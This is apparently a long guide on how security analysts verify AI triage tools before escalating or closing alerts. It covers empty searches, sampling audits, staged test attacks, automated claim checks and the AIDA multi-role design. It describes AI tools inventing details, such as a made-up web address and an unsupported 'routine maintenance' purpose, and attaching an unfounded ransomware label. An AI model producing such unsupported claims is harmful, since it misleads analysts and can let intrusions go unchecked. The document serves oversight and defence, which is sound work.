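The new record shows an administrator logon that the analyst can't yet explain, 12 minutes after a suspicious command on the same machine. This doesn't prove lateral movement, because an administrator may have been repairing the laptop and needed a file from the server.

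### Escalating before the checks are finished

At 14:53, the analyst still has to check the other hosts and speak to the people who might explain the logon, which will take about 15 minutes. She phones tier 2 first, tells them what she has confirmed and what she is still checking, and asks them to disregard the ransomware label.

Whether an analyst should finish her checks before escalating depends mainly on how likely the case is to be real. For example, she might put the chance at 80% and have 15 minutes of checks left, which we assume would expose a false alarm. An unnecessary investigation takes about 75 minutes, the average in Prophet Security's survey, so finishing the checks first has a 20% chance of saving that time, or 15 minutes on average. But it also has an 80% chance of giving a real intruder 15 more minutes, or 12 on average. Waiting therefore makes sense only if a minute of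 intruder access does less harm than losing about 1.25 minutes of an analyst's time. When an administrator account is active on a file server, the access surely does more harm than that.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for an ordinary alert. If the chance of an attack is 1%, finishing the checks first saves about 74 minutes of work and gives an intruder nine extra seconds, on average. The analyst should finish them unless each extra minute given to a real intruder would do harm equivalent to more than eight hours' work. Escalating every alert immediately would only move the queue from tier 1 to tier 2.

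In practice an analyst can use three conditions instead of a calculation. She should escalate first if:

- at least one suspicious fact comes from a record she has opened herself;
- the open questions could change the details of the case but are unlikely to make it harmless;
- the activity may still be going on, or has reached an important system or a powerful account.

The finance case meets all three after the logon search. It didn't at 14:40, when most of the alarming statements came from the AI. A summary full of unchecked claims can make a case look so urgent that analysts may skip the checks that would have corrected it. Having one confirmed record gives some protection against this.

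Practitioners tend to favour early escalation. A product security incident handler interviewed by Okada and colleagues considered it essential for analysts to state what they have examined and what they think of it, then promptly pass on any case that goes beyond their role. NIST advises against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggests prioritising them by factors such as the importance of the machine, the effect on data and how far the activity has progressed. It also warns that when teams deliberately hold back to watch an intruder, the attacker can gain more access or reach other systems. The danger is the same while an analyst checks a summary.

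### The best innocent explanation

While tier 2 starts work, the analyst checks the other hosts. The AI counted three names, but the company's inventory lists two of them under one device identifier. They belong to the same laptop, which the firewall recorded by its short name and the EDR by its full network name. So two other laptops contacted the address, both in the finance department and both that afternoon.

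This could make an attack seem more or less likely. A group of laptops in one department might have caught the same malware, or the IT department might have been installing new software on them. Installation tools often create scheduled tasks under the system account, and some use encoded PowerShell to download what they need. A technician might then have logged on to the file server with an administrator account. A software installation would fit every record she has so far.

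The analyst needs an innocent explanation specific enough to test. "Probably routine activity" would fit almost any record. If IT had been installing software, for example, there should be a job in the deployment system, the technician should remember the logon, and somebody should recognise the address. The ContextBuddy assistant takes a similar approach, showing evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one as the answer.

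NIST advises organisations to consider known false positives before declaring an incident. Okada and colleagues found that reports often don't show how the analyst examined other explanations, and their interviewees said this omission weakened confidence in the conclusion.

### Asking the system's owner

The deployment system shows no job for the finance laptops that day. This record may be incomplete, so the analyst also phones three people. The head of the desktop team knows of no installation, and the manager of the file server knows of no maintenance. The administrator whose account appears in the logon record says she was in a meeting at 14:19 and did not log on to the server.

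The analyst asks "What did your team run on the finance laptops this afternoon?" so that the owner has to supply the explanation. A busy person might just say yes to "Was this your team's update?" The analyst also calls a number from the staff directory, because an intruder who controls the administrator's account could answer an email or a chat message. Both precautions rest on reasoning, as none of the studies tested how analysts should put such questions.

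Practitioners consider local information essential. Several told Okada and colleagues that they often can't tell whether an alert is a false alarm without knowing what the machine does or whether the traffic is normal for the business. The university's analysts used local knowledge to settle alerts that the assistant had left uncertain. NIST also mentions owners, but mainly for their insight into which systems to protect and restore first.

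The innocent explanation has now failed every check the analyst could make. A contractor may still have done the work without telling anyone, or the administrator may have left a program running under her account. But the logon remains unexplained after a reasonable search, which is enough to justify escalating it to tier 2.

### Deciding and correcting the text

The decision is the same as the AI's recommendation to escalate, but the evidence for it is almost entirely different. At 15:09 the analyst replaces the summary:

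> At 14:07 UTC, a scheduled task on a finance laptop ran an encoded PowerShell command under the system account. The command downloaded and ran a script from an internet address that no company machine had contacted before today. Two other finance laptops contacted the same address this afternoon. At 14:19, an administrator account logged on to a file server from the first laptop. The account's owner says she did not log on. The desktop team and the server's manager know of no work that would explain these events. We do not yet know who created the task or what the script does.

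If the analyst left the old text in place, its errors would mislead tier 2, even though the case has reached the right team. They would waste time looking for an infected Word document that played no part in the case and for a fourth machine that doesn't exist. Worst of all, they would read that the attack had not spread and might leave the file server until last.

The ransomware label is gone because no record supported it. The AI had found no encrypted files or ransom note. NIST recommends first verifying that an incident has occurred, then estimating how serious and urgent it is. Deciding the type of incident, such as ransomware or a data breach, belongs to a more detailed review. An early label might lead a manager to shut down every shared drive in the company, or lead tier 2 to look for encryption, find none and conclude that the whole alert was false.

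### Checks before isolating a server

Escalating a false alarm takes up some of colleagues' time. Isolating a machine cuts off its network connections except to the security team's tools. This can stop other people's work, so it needs stronger evidence than escalation does. How much evidence is needed depends on the machine. If tier 2 wrongly isolates the finance laptop, one clerk loses an afternoon's work. The file server holds the data for a payroll run at 17:00, so isolating it by mistake could leave everyone at the company unpaid.

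Before anyone isolates the server, a person should confirm the following:

- **The machine.** The device identifier in the isolation request matches the server in the logon record. Server names often differ by a single digit.
- **The evidence.** Someone has opened the record and confirmed that the logon succeeded, when it happened in UTC and which machine it came from. The AI's summary is not enough.
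- **The effect.** The server's owner, or an up-to-date inventory, has shown what will stop working and for how long.
- **The authority.** The person who approves the action is entitled to do so. NIST notes that shutting down critical services may be a decision for the organisation's leadership, and that most incident response policies set out who may disconnect equipment.
- **The alternatives.** No smaller action would stop the intruder equally well.
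- **The current state.** Nobody has already dealt with the problem. On two of the university's tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's recommended action because someone had already disabled the user's account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

The first two checks take a few minutes, and in the finance case most of that work is already done. Establishing the effect and the authority during an attack can take much longer, so organisations do better to settle both in advance. NIST suggests writing containment criteria that account for the type of incident and how long the measure will last. As an example of ready-made procedures, it cites the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for civilian federal agencies.

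Tier 2 can decide about the server before it knows how the intruder got in, how old the reputation entry is or whether the attack will end in ransomware. In the invented case, tier 2 isolates the first laptop right after the analyst's phone call. It then disables the administrator account and ends its open sessions, because disabling an account doesn't always disconnect someone who is already logged in. These actions may stop the intruder without affecting payroll, and give the IT director time to decide about the server.

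If the server's files were becoming unreadable while the analyst watched, she would not have time for all six checks. She would confirm which machine was affected and isolate it under a rule the organisation had already approved. NIST recommends letting responders choose containment actions manually, and suggests that organisations also consider automating some of them, such as moving an infected machine to a separate network. An automatic containment rule should act on a direct measurement, such as how fast files are changing. In the finance case, a rule that acted on the AI's ransomware label would have isolated machines when there was no evidence of ransomware.

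## What should be checked before an alert is closed instead?

In the finance case, tier 2 could still have found the AI's errors if the analyst had missed them. But an analyst who accepts a recommendation to close an alert is usually the last person to look at it, so she needs to know that the AI's searches could have found an attack and that something harmless explains the activity.

A wrong closure can also hide later alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe systems that use confirmed false positives to adjust detection rules, and warn that this can create blind spots that an attacker controls. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how such exclusions accumulate, points out that narrowing a rule is permanent, whereas triage affects only one alert. If an analyst closes an alert about an intruder's remote-control session as helpdesk work, and a colleague then excludes the remote-control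 program from the rule, the intruder's next session won't raise an alert.

### When an empty search counts as evidence

The models in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed attacks after searches that found nothing. An empty search can still be valid evidence, as Tsegai and colleagues note, but only about the exact thing searched for.

The analyst should first confirm that the query ran. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that people can mistake a failed query for one that found nothing. If the query did run, whether the empty result is meaningful depends on four further conditions.

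The log source must have been collecting at the time. The same guidance describes an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which check passwords on a Windows network. A search covers those ten, and the result doesn't show that two are missing. SIEMs offer some help with this. Microsoft says that its SIEM, Sentinel, has a health table with the time, data connector name and status of each health event, though an administrator has to turn the feature on first. Microsoft's *Monitor the health of your data connectors* also describes a view of each machine's heartbeat, a regular signal that its logging software is running. But the software can keep running while one kind of record stops arriving, so it is better to search for any record of the same kind from the same machine in the same hour.

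The records must also still exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* warns that default retention periods are often too short and that many systems overwrite old logs when storage fills up. As a starting point, the centre's SIEM guidance suggests keeping administrative and security logs for at least a year and informational logs for 90 days. An organisation that follows this advice can't use its informational logs to show that no machine contacted an address six months ago. Older records may be in cheaper storage that an ordinary search doesn't cover.

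The third condition is that the search used the right identifier and time window. The errors with names, addresses and time zones described earlier can all produce an empty result. The length of the window also matters, because an intruder may wait, and a search of only the first half hour after an alert would miss anything they did later.

Finally, the activity must leave a record in the log. Windows doesn't record the full text of every PowerShell script unless an administrator turns that on, which the logging guidance recommends doing. SOCs also filter logs before storing them in the SIEM, as the centre recommends to limit cost and noise, so an event may be recorded on the laptop but not in the SIEM. Some intruders also delete logs. The surest check is to carry out the same activity harmlessly on a test machine and see whether the search finds it.

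### A search that fails and one that passes

In another invented case, EDR software reports at 09:12 UTC that a remote-control program has started on a marketing laptop. Helpdesk staff use such programs, and so do intruders. The AI tool recommends closing the alert because there is "no sign that the laptop was used to reach other machines". At 10:00 the analyst opens the search behind that statement, shown here in simplified form:

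```
logon records from the Active Directory servers
where  source_name = "MKT-LT-22"
and    time from 09:12 to 10:00 UTC
result: 0 records
```

She runs the same query over the past week. It again returns nothing, although the laptop's owner has logged on every morning. These servers identify the laptop by its network address and leave the name blank, so the query could never have found anything. She writes another one, using the port numbers that remote logins and file sharing normally use:

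```
outgoing connections recorded by the EDR
where  device_id = "7f3a-22c9"
and    port in (22, 445, 3389, 5985, 5986)
and    time from 09:12 to 10:00 UTC
result: 0 records
```

This query returns the laptop's 17:40 connection to a file server when run on the previous day's data, so it can find such connections.

| Condition | AI's search | Analyst's search |
|---|---|---|
| The source was collecting | Fails: two of 12 servers send no logs to the SIEM | Passes: the EDR has 212 other connections from the laptop in the same period |
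| The records still exist | Passes: the SIEM keeps them for a year | Passes: the EDR keeps them for 30 days |
| The identifier and window are right | Fails: the servers don't log the laptop's name | Passes: the device identifier comes from the alert, and the EDR uses UTC |
| The activity would leave a record | Fails in part: logons with an account local to one machine never reach these servers | Passes: a test login last month left a record |

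The AI's statement may well have been true, but its search didn't support it. The analyst's search is evidence that the laptop opened no connection on those ports in those 48 minutes. It doesn't show whether somebody copied files out through the remote-control program, or stole a password and used it from another computer.

### Evidence of a benign cause

Evidence of a benign cause shows what happened, while even a good search that finds nothing rules out only one thing an intruder might have done. In the marketing case, the helpdesk has a ticket for this laptop, opened at 09:05. The program's own log shows a technician's account connecting at 09:12 from the helpdesk's network, and the technician confirms by phone that the session was hers. These records match the alert's machine, time and account, and the ticket predates the alert.

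The AI might instead have written that the program is "a common support tool", which would be true even if an intruder had started it. An explanation can also cover only part of the activity. If the technician's session ended at 09:30 and the program started again at 09:45, her account of that session doesn't explain the restart.

Okada and colleagues include a poorly supported closure in their example output from MESSALA, their system for evaluating SOC reports. An intrusion detection system had flagged unusual characters in network traffic, and the report classed the alert as a false positive because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes". MESSALA's feedback was that the report didn't explain how those characters fitted normal business traffic. Somebody may have confirmed it, but a later reader can't tell who did or what they looked at.

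Many alerts will have neither a confirmed cause nor a strong reason to escalate. A SOC that closes them should mark them "cause unknown" instead of "benign", so that nobody later uses them to justify narrowing a rule. The label also makes them easy to find for an audit.

### The case for closing alerts unseen

Some researchers argue that analysts shouldn't review benign verdicts at all. Microsoft's phishing agent already closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the others. Bono calls this arrangement "resolve-benign" and defends it with his trial, in which seeing a harmless verdict made analysts more likely to call the email harmless, whether or not the verdict was right. He argues that checking benign verdicts therefore adds little protection and takes a lot of time. In the trial, analysts spent about 37 of their 50 minutes per queue on the 20 emails the agent had cleared.

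*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an automated triage system, similarly claims that SOCs lose money through wasted attention, not missed attacks. The system escalates alerts that pass a strict confidence threshold, as well as any on which it is highly uncertain. It files the rest in an archive that analysts may choose to review. The system also includes quarterly reports on whether it still catches enough attacks.

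Bono's conclusion depends on how many attacks the agent misses. Its perfect score on his emails is weak evidence because only 11 of them were malicious, and an agent that misses 20% of attacks would still catch all 11 about one time in 12. His less favourable scenario assumes that 20% miss rate, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The trial's error rates give a rough estimate of what different kinds of review would achieve with such an agent.

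| Arrangement | Malicious emails missed |
|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 21% |
| AI, with its harmless verdicts closed unseen | 30% |
| AI, with analysts reviewing every email and seeing the verdict | 19% |
| AI, with analysts reviewing its harmless verdicts without seeing them | 13% |

The last row combines results from two groups of analysts, and no group in the trial worked that way. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, which suggests that even this kind of review is more useful than Bono acknowledges.

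The harm done by a missed attack matters as much. For each queue, reviewing the cleared emails caught 0.54 attacks and raised about 2.7 false alarms. Leaving aside the analysts' time, review is therefore worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than about five false alarms. Bono's trial scored a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which is just too low to justify review. A SOC that considers a miss a hundred times worse would conclude from the same data that review is worthwhile.

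Reviewing cleared emails is much less worthwhile when attacks are rare. One in 20 of the cleared emails in the trial was malicious, so analysts spent a little over an hour for each attack they caught. At the same speed and catch rate, they would spend about 56 hours per attack if one in 1,000 were malicious, and about 560 hours if one in 10,000 were. The catch rate would probably also fall as analysts got used to finding nothing.

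### The case for a higher standard

Tsegai and colleagues argue the opposite, that closing an alert should take stronger evidence than escalating it, and they built AIDA on this rule. They assume that the tool's miss rate is high or unknown, and that a missed attack can grow into a breach. The high miss rates in ALERT-BENCH support the first assumption for some tools.

Because models missed many attack cases in his simulation, Canale concludes that a fixed policy should set in advance which alerts a model may close. He recommends sending alerts with rare, severe signals or very high risk scores to analysts whatever the model's verdict. Across three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attack cases reached analysts this way. The model handled the other 25 and missed none, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, it missed four cases. The policy therefore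 kept most of the saving in analysts' time without relying on the model to judge most attacks.

The two sides disagree more about miss rates and costs than about method. Neither expects analysts to read thousands of harmless alerts to find one attack. Bono's finding is about people who could see the agent's verdict, so it supports changing how people review alerts as much as it supports ending review. Closing alerts without human review is reasonable for low-risk alert types if the tool rarely misses attacks of those types, and each SOC has to measure this on its own alerts.

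### What a clean sample shows

The usual way to check closures is to examine a random sample. If a share *p* of all closures are missed attacks, the chance that *n* random closures contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on *p* when the sample contains no missed attacks. The table applies this to a SOC that closes 2,000 alerts a day.

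| Random closures checked, with no missed attack | Share of closures that could still be missed attacks | Number a day among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

Even if a reviewer checks 300 closures and finds nothing wrong, the centre could still be missing 20 attack alerts a day, which would be a disaster. That figure assumes that reviewers recognise every attack in the sample. If they catch only 54%, as the analysts did with wrongly cleared emails in Bono's trial, the centre could be missing nearly 37 a day.

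A sample of closed alerts shows what share of them were attacks, but not what share of attacks the tool closed. In ALERT-BENCH, 99.3% of the alerts that AIDA closed were benign, yet it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. The two shares differ more as attacks become rarer, and only the share of attacks closed shows how likely the tool is to miss the next attack.

Reviewers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a missed attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites figures from a SOC with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks caused 0.01% of them, 27% were attack attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% had a legitimate business explanation. A random sample of 300 alerts from that SOC would contain about 80 failed attempts and most likely no true attack. If one reviewer counts closing one of these attempts as an error and another doesn't, their results can't be compared.

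### How SOCs sample closed alerts

*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes daily checks at Expel, which runs a SOC for other companies. The method comes from factories, which inspect a few items from each batch. Expel uses ISO 2859-1, an international standard that sets the sample size based on batch size. Software randomly picks 20 of about 500 alerts each day. An inspector goes through each with a check sheet, fixes any defects and records them. If there are too many defects, the day fails. Recurring defects led Expel to automate some tasks, including its investigation of alerts from Amazon's cloud.

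Peters and Hencinski set the limit at four defects, and they give the same limit for a sample of only three incidents. Under the standard, the limit is a percentage of items, so the four may mean 4%. Such a check is better at finding careless work than rare attacks. A sample of 20 alerts with no defects is still consistent with a defect rate of up to 14% for that day. At 20 alerts a day, a month's sample is 600, and if none of them has a defect, the upper bound falls to 0.5%.

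Companies that sell AI triage describe similar checks. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, says that Intezer's analysts review a random 5% of the alerts its system processes. Dropzone AI uses the same ISO standard and prioritises reducing missed attacks over reducing false alarms. PwC, in an announcement for its own AI agent that reviews every ticket, puts the usual sample at about 10%. A SOC that closes 2,000 alerts a day would review 100 of them at a 5% rate, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. Even if a month of these reviews found no missed attacks, the SOC could still be missing two a day.

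Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes a more selective system at InfoGuard, a Swiss company that runs a SOC. Software groups cases by criticality and by the type of sensor that raised them, and each group has its own review quota. The software then draws cases at random every week, with critical cases far more likely to be picked. An overlooked serious incident falls in the worst of three error classes, which has the lowest tolerance, so minor paperwork faults can't hide it. Poor results lead to larger samples and stricter limits, and a run of good results leads to smaller samples. Reducing the checks makes sense for common errors but is risky for missed attacks, because a SOC should expect a run of clean samples even if its tool misses many of the attacks.

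A risk-weighted sample can find far more missed attacks than a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily closures involve administrator accounts or important servers, or have no known cause, and two of those 100 are missed attacks. A random sample of 100 closures a day would find one missed attack about every ten days. A sample of 60 from the risky group and 40 from the rest would find more than one a day. But if the two missed attacks were among the ordinary closures, the weighted sample would find one only about every 24 days, so it should always include some ordinary closures. The 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately.

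Alerts closed after searches that found no records belong in the risky group. In ALERT-BENCH, alerts that the five approaches closed without finding any records were about twice as likely to be attacks as the other alerts they closed.

### Hiding the verdict from the second reviewer

Sampling fails if the reviewer just agrees with the AI. In a blind second review, another analyst judges the alert from the original records without seeing the AI's verdict, its summary or the first analyst's decision. The evidence for this is indirect, because Bono's control group, which did not see the AI's verdict, did better on the wrongly cleared emails but was not reviewing anyone else's decision. The control group also raised about eight false alarms for each of those attacks it caught, compared with five for the analysts who saw the verdict. Blind review would therefore add a lot of work across a whole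 queue, but a manageable amount for a small sample.

Removing the verdict from the screen may not be enough, because a reviewer who knows that every sampled alert was closed also knows what the AI decided. Mixing in some escalated alerts and known attacks prevents this, and the known attacks also show how often reviewers miss one. If reviewers miss two in ten of the known attacks, an audit that found no wrongly closed alerts is weaker evidence than it seems, and its upper bound on the rate of wrong closures should rise by a quarter.

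### Planting test attacks

A SOC can stage harmless attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts get closed, rather than wait for attacks to turn up in a sample of closed alerts. Staging attacks directly measures the share that the tool misses.

Suppose a SOC stages 60 test attacks in a quarter and the tool wrongly closes three of them, or 5%. With so few tests, chance alone could have produced a different figure. The Wilson interval, which Tsegai and colleagues also use, gives a range for the true rate:

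**(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

Here *p* is 0.05, *n* is 60 and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of about 2% to 14%. The simpler textbook formula would put the lower end below zero, which is impossible for a miss rate.

The range is wide but still useful. If the SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attack, it has about 73 attack alerts a year. At a 5% miss rate, it would close about four of them, with a plausible range of one to ten. By comparison, finding no attacks in 300 closed alerts could rule out only a rate of more than 20 missed attacks a day.

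The Australian Cyber Security Centre's SIEM guidance recommends regular exercises of this kind to test logging and detection rules, though it doesn't discuss AI triage. It suggests repeating well-known techniques, such as scanning from inside the network or stealing passwords from a Windows computer's memory, to track improvement, and occasionally trying new kinds of attack. The exercises also show which techniques leave a record, which helps analysts judge how much weight to give later searches that find nothing.

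Test attacks can be too easy. Canale's recommended system detected 88% of attacks of the kinds he had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of the kinds he had held back. Those rates are for detection, not triage, but a tool that has learned from past alerts could have the same weakness. A SOC that stages the same few attacks every quarter may measure a steadily falling miss rate that doesn't apply to a new intruder. The 60 tests should also be separate attacks. Sixty alerts from six exercises would provide much less evidence, because a tool that misjudges one alert in an attack tends to misjudge the others.

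The test attack should run on a real machine with ordinary activity around it. Searches on an artificial alert would return nothing simply because there were no other records to find, and a machine called "redteam-test" would reveal the test. Neither the tool nor the analysts on shift should be given any indication of which alerts are tests. Someone outside the shift needs the full list, with machines and times, so that nobody shuts down a server over an exercise or dismisses a real intruder as part of one.

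## Which checks can software make?

Software can run some of the analyst's checks on every alert, including those nobody has time to open. Ordinary code can compare a statement with the record it cites and will give the same answer every time. It can't determine whether the record justifies the conclusion, so some tools use a second language model for that check, but this model can also be wrong.

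### Checks that need no model

These checks work best if the AI tool lists its claims separately, each with the identifiers of its source records. Code can also find some claims in ordinary prose, because network addresses, file hashes, CVE numbers and times have recognisable formats.

Manivannan and Alharthi define a factual claim as any statement that names an identifier, time, object, event, count or number of bytes. They require every such claim to follow from a record the tool collected, and no claim may supply a value for a field that the records lack.

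| Check | What the software does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cited record exists | Looks for its identifier in the results of the tool's searches | The record has nothing to do with the claim |
| Quoted values match | Compares each address, hash, account and count with the record | The model draws a wrong conclusion from correct values |
| Identifiers and times agree | Converts times to UTC and compares device identifiers across records | Several people share the account |
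| Technique and vulnerability numbers are real | Looks them up in the current ATT&CK and CVE lists | The number is real but belongs to another technique or flaw |
| Failed queries are separate from empty ones | Stores each query's status with its result | The query ran correctly but searched the wrong log |
| Every claim has a source | Flags claims that cite no record | The summary omits something important, so there is no claim to flag |

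Comparing values would have caught the web address that the university's assistant invented, but it would have missed the assistant's mix-up over the VirusTotal page because the hash there was genuine.

Looking up a technique or vulnerability number only confirms that it exists, so it is a weak check on its own. T1059.003 is a valid label, but it refers to the Windows Command Shell and is wrong for a PowerShell alert. Software can do better by comparing the label with the program named in the process record, or a CVE number with the latest scan of the machine. Scans miss some flaws, so a mismatch with the scan doesn't prove the claim false, but it does give the analyst a specific claim to check.

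AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, distinguishes failed searches from those that found nothing. A program with no language model runs every search. It checks the search terms, retries temporary failures, and labels each result as successful, empty or failed before any model reads it. If the model later writes "no related activity", other software can check whether the search behind that statement ran.

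Manivannan and Alharthi also try to prevent false claims by leaving missing fields out of the model's prompt. Code draws the diagram of the attack, using only recorded values. It links two identities only if the cloud provider's identity service reported the connection, never because their names look similar.

When a claim fails a check, the software should remove or mark it. Asking the model for a better citation is risky, because the model may cite another real record that passes the check without supporting the claim.

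### A false claim that passes

Suppose the AI tool in the invented finance case had found the logon to the file server and produced this entry:

```
claim:      At 14:19 UTC, adm-patel logged on to FS-02 from
            FIN-LT-07 to carry out routine maintenance.
technique:  T1021.002
sources:    logon record 88213, address record 5107
```

The technique number refers to reaching another machine through Windows file sharing. The software would check the entry as follows.

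1. Both records appear in the results of the tool's searches.
2. The logon record contains the account adm-patel, the server FS-02 and a network address. The address record assigns that address to FIN-LT-07.
3. The logon record gives the time as 15:19 British Summer Time, which is 14:19 UTC. The laptop held the address all afternoon.
4. T1021.002 is in the current ATT&CK list.
5. Both queries ran successfully.
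6. The claim cites its sources.

The entry passes every check but is false. The account's owner was in a meeting, and neither record gives a reason for the logon. The model added "to carry out routine maintenance" itself, and that phrase could lead an analyst to close the alert.

A stricter format would make this harder. The SOC could require the tool to state an activity's purpose as a separate claim, and accept only certain records as support, such as a change ticket or a job in the deployment system. The maintenance claim would then fail, because a logon record is the wrong kind of evidence. But if the tool cited a ticket for work on a different server, somebody would still have to notice that the ticket didn't explain the logon.

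Such errors matter because models can misjudge an attack even when they cite its traces correctly. In Canale's simulation, the models wrongly closed many attack alerts, yet 56% to 68% of the events they cited for such alerts belonged to the attack.

### When a model reviews its own decision

Asking the same model to recheck its inferences introduced more errors than it corrected when Tsegai and colleagues tested it on ALERT-BENCH, although it is the simplest check to run. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

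The next table shows the effect on attacks and false alarms. Some of its counts were calculated from the published scores.

| Approach | Attack alerts caught (of 225), before and after review | False alarms (of 1,022), before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 116 → 110 | 8 → 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 121 → 67 | 16 → 69 |

Self-Refine mostly rated more alerts as suspicious, but they were the wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification escalated almost the same number of alerts after the review as before it (136 versus 137), but about half of them were now false alarms. A manager who monitored only the number of escalations would have missed this change.

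Newer models may review themselves better than GPT-4.1 did, but a SOC should measure this before relying on it. To allow this, the tool only has to save its decision before and after the review.

### How AIDA separates the roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these failures. It uses one language model in three roles, each with its own instructions and view of the case.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and chooses up to five searches.
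2. The search program runs them and adds the results to a ledger. This record is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but never change or delete them.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposal. It states whether the alert is an attack, cites the ledger entries that support this, and gives a confidence score. It must commit once it has used its five searches.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the ledger, then looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal or for important evidence that is missing. Its instructions tell it to agree if the proposal is sound.
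5. The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or requests another round of searches for something specific, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge applies AIDA's stricter standard for closing alerts. It requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it requires either an innocent explanation supported by evidence or an investigation thorough enough to show that the alert contains no sign of an attack. Under its instructions, finding no related events is not sufficient by itself to close an alert.

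In one published example, a mail account logged in seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist classified this as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins came too close together for a person typing. The Adversary's counterargument was that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

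AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that came from the attack. On average, it made 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The simpler approaches made about the same number of searches before either decision. Each alert took AIDA about 13 seconds and cost $0.11 in model fees. At 3,000 alerts a day, the fees would be about $330 a day, compared with about $50 for the simplest approach.

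### What the extra roles contributed

The Adversary and the Judge account for little of the fall in missed attacks. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 proposals. All 31 were false alarms, so the Strategist's proposals had missed only seven attacks before the Judge reviewed them.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time, using 300 of the alerts. The counts below are calculated from their published rates. Models process text as word fragments called tokens.

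| Roles | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary (Adversary decides) | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The differences in missed attacks are too small to rank the versions. The full system reduced false alarms from five to one, but processed more than five times as much text as the Strategist alone. The reduction may justify the extra processing, since each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. But the main reason to add reviewers is to catch missed attacks, and the extra reviewers did not do that in these tests.

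Better searching probably explains much of the improvement. AIDA found at least one record for every attack alert, and only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with between 97 and 208 for the other approaches. The Strategist's instructions are to try different search terms and time windows when a search finds nothing. They include a warning that wrongly closing an alert is the worse mistake, and a note that the alert's text may be the only evidence of scanning.

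This last piece of advice applies well to the test, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts were web scans. AIDA missed three of the web scans and four of the other five alerts. The overall miss rate of 3.1% is therefore almost entirely a result about web scans, and five alerts are too few to estimate a rate for other attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues based AIDA's design on failures they had found in the 1,247 alerts they later used to test it. They used 170 other alerts to adjust its instructions, but these came from the same simulated network and attack. AIDA may therefore do worse on unfamiliar data. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

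Agreement between the roles also didn't reliably mean that the answer was correct. The Adversary rates the strength of its challenge to each proposal from 0 to 1. It gave 0.8 or more to all 31 proposals that the Judge overturned, and 0.2 or less to all the others. AIDA's 19 remaining errors were all among those others, so a SOC that sent only disputed cases to an analyst would have caught none of them. One likely reason is that the same model played every role. The Adversary also can't run its own searches, and with GPT-4.1 the Judge never triggered a second round.

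The arrangement's performance also depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a SOC can run on its own computers, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, detected only five of the 54 attack alerts. The extra rounds triggered by Llama's Judge corrected 18 decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

### A fixed policy on what the model may close

Canale's fixed policy instead limits what a wrong verdict can do. It relies partly on a risk score that ordinary software calculates for each person, device or service. Every suspicious signal raises the score:

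**new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)**

**weight = signal's score ÷ (1 + firings per day ÷ 10)**

The second formula gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often. A signal with a score of 0.6 has a weight of almost 0.6 if its rule hardly ever fires, but only 0.2 if the rule fires 20 times a day. If three signals with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 occur on one laptop in quick succession, the laptop's risk rises from 0 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens. Part of each signal's weight passes to linked accounts and devices.

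The policy then works as follows:

- An alert with a rare and severe signal goes straight to an analyst.
- An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to an analyst, without a call to the model.
- The model reads the remaining alerts and may close one only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.
- Analysts receive everything the model doesn't close.

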